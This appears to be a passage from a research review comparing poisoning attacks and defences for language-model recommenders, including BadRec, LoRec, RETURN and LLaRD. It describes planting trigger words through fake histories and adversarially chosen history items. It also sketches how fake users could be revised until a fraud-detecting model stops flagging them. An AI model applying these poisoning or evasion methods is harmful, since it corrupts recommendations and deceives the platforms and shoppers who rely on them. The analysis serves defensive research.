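None of the recommender studies discussed so far tests the same poison while changing only the language model's size or only its starting weights, from pretrained to random. BadRec used one pretrained model for each recommender. AlignPoison replaced Qwen with a slightly smaller Llama model, which changed the model family, pretraining and size at once.

A model with random starting weights is an awkward control for attacks through titles. Because it hasn't learned language, it would recommend badly whatever its training data, and it might fail to learn the trigger only because it had learned very little overall. The comparison is easier with item codes, since a model without pretraining can still make fairly accurate recommendations from them. A researcher would still have to check whether any difference in the attack's success came from the pretrained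 model's greater accuracy.

The Pythia models would allow a more gradual test, because they come in several sizes and their developers have published versions from many points in pretraining. A researcher could fine-tune a recommender from each version on the same histories, with the same few hundred fake ones mixed in. In half of the runs, the fake histories could plant a trigger word. In the other half, they could promote a kettle to people whose histories give no reason to want one. If pretrained knowledge dilutes false preferences but amplifies triggers, more pretraining should make the kettle harder to promote and the trigger easier to plant.

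## Whether language knowledge helps against noisy histories and fake accounts

None of the attack studies discussed so far put the same fake accounts into both a text-based and an ID-based recommender. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did so in *LoRec*, while testing a defence that uses a language model to spot fake users. They trained SASRec once with text vectors for the items and once with ID vectors. The target items gained about 40% less exposure in the text version than in the ID version under one attack, but more under the other.

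### The same attacks on text vectors and ID vectors

The comparison covers two Amazon datasets, video games (61,521 users and 33,243 products) and art supplies (71,364 users and 61,505 products). The attacker's budget was 1%, presumably of users, which would be about 615 fake accounts for video games and 714 for art supplies. The fake accounts promoted five products that the clean model never put in any user's top 50.

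The two attacks were Bandwagon and DP, a 2021 attack on deep-learning recommenders that uses a poisoned model's predictions to choose the fake clicks. The table shows the targets' percentage exposure in the top 50, with the reported margins.

| Dataset | Attack | ID vectors | Text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Bandwagon | 1.52 ± 0.68 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Games | DP | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
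| Arts | Bandwagon | 7.10 ± 3.85 | 4.08 ± 1.17 |
| Arts | DP | 1.71 ± 0.63 | 1.98 ± 0.53 |

The Bandwagon results fit the idea that shared text weakens the effect of fake clicks, but the error ranges are too wide to be sure. The only pair of results whose ranges don't overlap is DP on Games, where the text version did worse. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the text encoder or whether training updated it, and both could affect how much a fake click on one product influences others.

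The choice of sequence network affected the targets' exposure more than the choice between text and IDs. Bandwagon accounts on Games gave the targets 1.62% exposure in GRU4Rec, 0.90% in SASRec and 0.23% in FMLPRec, apparently all with text vectors. The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, whereas switching SASRec from IDs to text changed exposure by a factor of 1.7 at most.

Fake accounts barely affected RecFormer in the 2024 tests, but they were much more effective against text-based SASRec. On Arts, Random and Bandwagon accounts raised the targets' exposure from zero to 5.6% and 4.1%, at least 50 times the average product's 0.08%. The attacker had about 700 accounts for five targets, whereas the RecFormer attack probably shared 100 accounts among more than a thousand targets. RecFormer is a different model, but thinly spread accounts now seem a more likely explanation for its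 flat results than protection from text.

### Random noise is a mild test

Histories also contain accidental clicks, and a recommender might use its knowledge of language to discount them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4DSR*, tested this by replacing items in Amazon video-game histories with random ones. Replacing about 20% of the items reduced performance by 41% for ID-based SASRec and by 36% for LLaRA, the language-model recommender that BadRec later attacked. *LLM4DSR* doesn't specify the performance metric.

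Wang and colleagues added the noise before dividing the data, so it was in both the training and the test histories. If they also kept the random replacements as correct answers in the test, 20% of those answers were products no model could have predicted. That alone would lower each model's accuracy by about a fifth.

LLaRA's small advantage isn't consistent either. The published results for 10% noise cover three datasets and two accuracy measures, and the table shows the percentage loss in accuracy compared with the original data.

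| Dataset | SASRec, NDCG@20 | LLaRA, NDCG@20 | SASRec, HR@20 | LLaRA, HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 16 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| Toys | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 |
| Films | 17 | 17 | 17 | 15 |

LLaRA is an imperfect test of whether text helps against false clicks, because it uses ID vectors as well as titles, and false clicks can affect it through those vectors.

Random noise is also much easier to withstand than an attack, because it spreads false clicks over thousands of products and no single product gains much, whereas fake accounts all favour the same few. Carefully chosen false clicks also do more damage to accuracy. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) inserted three items into each test history given to the language-model recommender P5. On LastFM, random items cut its top-five hit rate by 7%, and items chosen to mislead it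 cut the rate by 66%.

### Finding the item that doesn't belong

A language model might help more as a separate filter. But when Wang and colleagues first asked an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to pick out the noise in 50 histories, more than 40% of its answers were nonsensical, and it often labelled every item in a history as noise.

They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 histories in which they had replaced one item with a random one. The model learned to identify the random item and suggest a replacement. In a history of dramas, romances and comedies, it flagged "Escape from the Planet of the Apes" with a probability of 0.967 and suggested "The Man from Snowy River" instead.

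With 10% noise on Games, filtering raised SASRec's NDCG@20 from 0.0252 to 0.0292, close to the 0.0299 it scored without added noise. LLaRA's score rose from 0.0202 to 0.0252, compared with 0.0261 without added noise. LLaRA already had a language model and the titles, so the gain suggests that ordinary recommender training had not taught it to ignore false clicks. The filter worked less well on Toys, where it recovered about a quarter of SASRec's loss and none of LLaRA's.

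Much of the benefit came from the replacements the language model suggested. When Wang and colleagues deleted the flagged items from the noisy Games data without replacing them, SASRec's score rose to 0.0264, less than a third of the full gain. On the original Games data, deletion alone lowered the score from 0.0299 to 0.0241, while replacement raised it to 0.0315. The language model therefore acted partly as a second recommender, adding plausible items to people's histories.

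The filter's task was also easy because its training examples contained the same kind of random swap as the test data. A fake account that clicks related kitchen products and then the seller's kettle would have no out-of-place item to detect.

*Unleashing the Power of Large Language Model for Denoising Recommendation* (Wang and Sui, 2025) uses a language model in a similar way for two recommenders, GMF (a form of matrix factorisation) and LightGCN (which learns from a network of users and items). Its system, LLaRD, has the model read descriptions and reviews, rate how well each past item suits the user, and mark some of the poor matches as noise. It also suggests new links between users and items. A further training step decides which links to keep.

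The LLaRD paper tests its method by adding false interactions to the training data at rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, while keeping the test data clean. It reports that LLaRD was more accurate than every competing method at all four levels, on both Amazon books and Steam games, and that its accuracy losses stayed relatively stable.

But LLaRD was already far ahead without added noise. With LightGCN on Amazon books, its top 20 recommendations included 20.3% of the items users went on to choose, compared with 10.1% for LightGCN alone and 17.8% for the best earlier method. When Wang and Sui removed the step that matches the recommender to the language model's output, LLaRD still reached 18.6%, so only about a sixth of its gain over LightGCN alone depended on that step. On Steam, the share was about 30%.

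### Asking a language model who looks fraudulent

LoRec evaluates whole users rather than single clicks. It lists the titles and other details of the items in a user's history and prompts Llama 2 to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. A small network turns the model's output into a vector. A second network takes the recommender's own item vectors and predictions for the same history and learns to produce a similar vector.

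The second network also trains on labelled fakes, which Zhang and colleagues generated with the Bandwagon attack, in a number equal to 10% of the users. It then gives every user a probability of being fake. At regular intervals, users above the average probability lose one point from a running score ξ, and the others gain a little. A user's weight in training the recommender is

w = σ(ξ) / σ(ξ₀)

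where ξ₀ is the starting score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the starting score is 2, a user flagged four times in a row drops to −2 and keeps 14% of the original weight. After six flags, only 2% is left. Real users sometimes score above the average too, but they should regain weight in other rounds.

The table shows the targets' exposure in text-based SASRec, in per cent. MIND is a news dataset. Rev is an attack that optimises the fake clicks mathematically, and it ran out of memory on the two larger datasets. "Language model only" is a simpler detector that uses only Llama 2's assessment.

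| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Best earlier defence | Language model only | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Random | 0.889 | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games | Bandwagon | 0.904 | 0.756 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games | DP | 0.458 | 0.334 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games | Rev | 0.858 | 0.362 | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts | Random | 5.646 | 3.520 | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts | Bandwagon | 4.078 | 3.542 | 0.679 | 0.436 |
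| Arts | DP | 1.978 | 1.676 | 0.790 | 0.440 |
| MIND | Random | 0.215 | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| MIND | Bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND | DP | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

Zhang and colleagues report that LoRec cut exposure by an average of 79% on Games, 52% on Arts and 95% on MIND, compared with the best earlier defence. The Arts figure seems to be a mistake, since their own results give about 82%.

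Not all of this comes from the language model, because LoRec still beat the earlier defences when Zhang and colleagues removed Llama 2 and left only the labelled fakes and the recommender's feedback. Llama 2's assessment helped more against DP than against Bandwagon, probably because the detector had labelled examples of Bandwagon accounts but none of DP accounts. Larger versions of Llama 2 generally gave better protection.

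LoRec also protected the ID-based version of SASRec. Under the Bandwagon attack, the targets' exposure fell from 1.52% to 0.29% on Games and from 7.10% to 0.61% on Arts. Under the DP attack, it fell from 0.28% to 0.09% on Games and from 1.71% to 0.22% on Arts. A platform can therefore use item descriptions to detect fake users while its recommender uses only item IDs. This would give the recommender some protection without making its scores depend on titles that sellers can edit.

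### Using other people's clicks to clean a history

Ning and colleagues, who also built BadRec, used behaviour to protect a language-model recommender. Their system, RETURN, cleans a user's history at the moment of recommendation, without retraining the model. It defends against a test-time attack that aims to make recommendations worse rather than promote an item. The attack uses an existing method, CheatAgent, in which a language model chooses three misleading items for each user's history. In practice, an attacker might get false items into a history through clickbait, though a seller could hardly tailor them to each shopper as CheatAgent does.

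RETURN checks each item against a large set of other users' histories. For each pair of items in the history, it looks up how often they occur the same number of places apart elsewhere:

o_ij = (times i and j occur at that distance) / (times i and any item occur at that distance)

An item's score is the sum of these shares over the rest of the history. If 20 of a kettle's 100 neighbours in the other histories are teapots, a teapot next to the kettle adds 0.2 to the kettle's score. A hose clamp that never occurs at the right distance from anything else in the history scores zero.

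RETURN finds the few items with the lowest scores, deletes those that score zero, and replaces the others with products that fit the history better. It makes ten cleaned versions of the history, with slightly different numbers of changes, and combines the ten sets of recommendations by vote. The table shows P5's top-five hit rate, in per cent, with item numbers assigned in sequence.

| Dataset | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then cleaned | No attack, but cleaned |
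|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML1M (films) | 21.2 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| LastFM (music) | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 14.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 10.1 |

The attack cut the hit rate by 69%, 66% and 39%, and cleaning roughly halved each loss. Adding an instruction to the prompt to allow for noise in the history had almost no effect (6.2% on ML1M). A similar instruction had also failed to stop BadRec.

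Ning and colleagues say that RETURN can almost maintain performance for users who are not under attack, but on ML1M those users' hit rate fell by a fifth. A platform that can't tell which histories contain false items would have to clean them all. On ML1M, cleaning raises the hit rate by 7.4 points for attacked users and lowers it by 4.4 for the rest, so it would improve the average only if more than 37% of users were under attack. On LastFM the threshold would be about 18%. The last Taobao figure is doubtful, because cleaned histories shouldn't do worse without an attack than with one. It is also identical to the result of another test in which RETURN cleaned attacked Taobao histories only once.

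P5 is also an awkward example of a model that relies on language, because in these tests it identified items by number. Knowledge of kettles or films could hardly help it recognise a false click. Ning and colleagues report that RETURN also helped TALLRec, which uses item titles, but most of their evidence concerns P5.

### Each defence needs a signal the attacker left alone

LoRec and RETURN rely on different evidence. Fake accounts add false clicks but don't change product descriptions, so LoRec can use a language model to detect odd combinations of clicked products. When false items appear in one shopper's history, other shoppers' histories remain true, so RETURN can use them to find the items that don't fit.

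By the same logic, clicks should help expose an edited title. If a seller rewrites her kettle's title to resemble a bestselling coffee maker's, the kettle's past buyers stay the same, and a platform could check whether they resemble the coffee maker's buyers. RETURN doesn't test this, because its attack changed histories, not titles. The check wouldn't work for a product with no past buyers.

An attacker who changes both signals weakens both defences. PUDA, for example, combined rewritten titles with fake histories. Fake accounts can also corrupt the click data that RETURN relies on. When Ning and colleagues added random items to that data at rates of 15% and 30%, RETURN worked at least as well as before. But random items rarely form the same pair twice. IndirectAD and AlignPoison put the same pair into many histories, which could lead RETURN to treat the two products as related.

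LoRec has a similar weakness if the fake histories make sense. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes Agent4SR, an attack in which language models act as fake users, interacting with items much as people do and giving false ratings to change a target's exposure. According to the survey, such data is often more realistic than that of older attacks and therefore harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec on four older attacks that did not use language models to write the fake histories. An attacker could also ask a similar model LoRec's question about fraud and revise each fake history until the answer no longer suggested fraud.

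Fake accounts with plausible histories still leave a trace, because they have to click the target. If a hundred of them click a kettle that had ten genuine clicks, each history may look normal, but the kettle's total rises from 10 to 110. LoRec prompts Llama 2 about one user at a time, so that total is never in the model's input, but the platform can find it by counting clicks.
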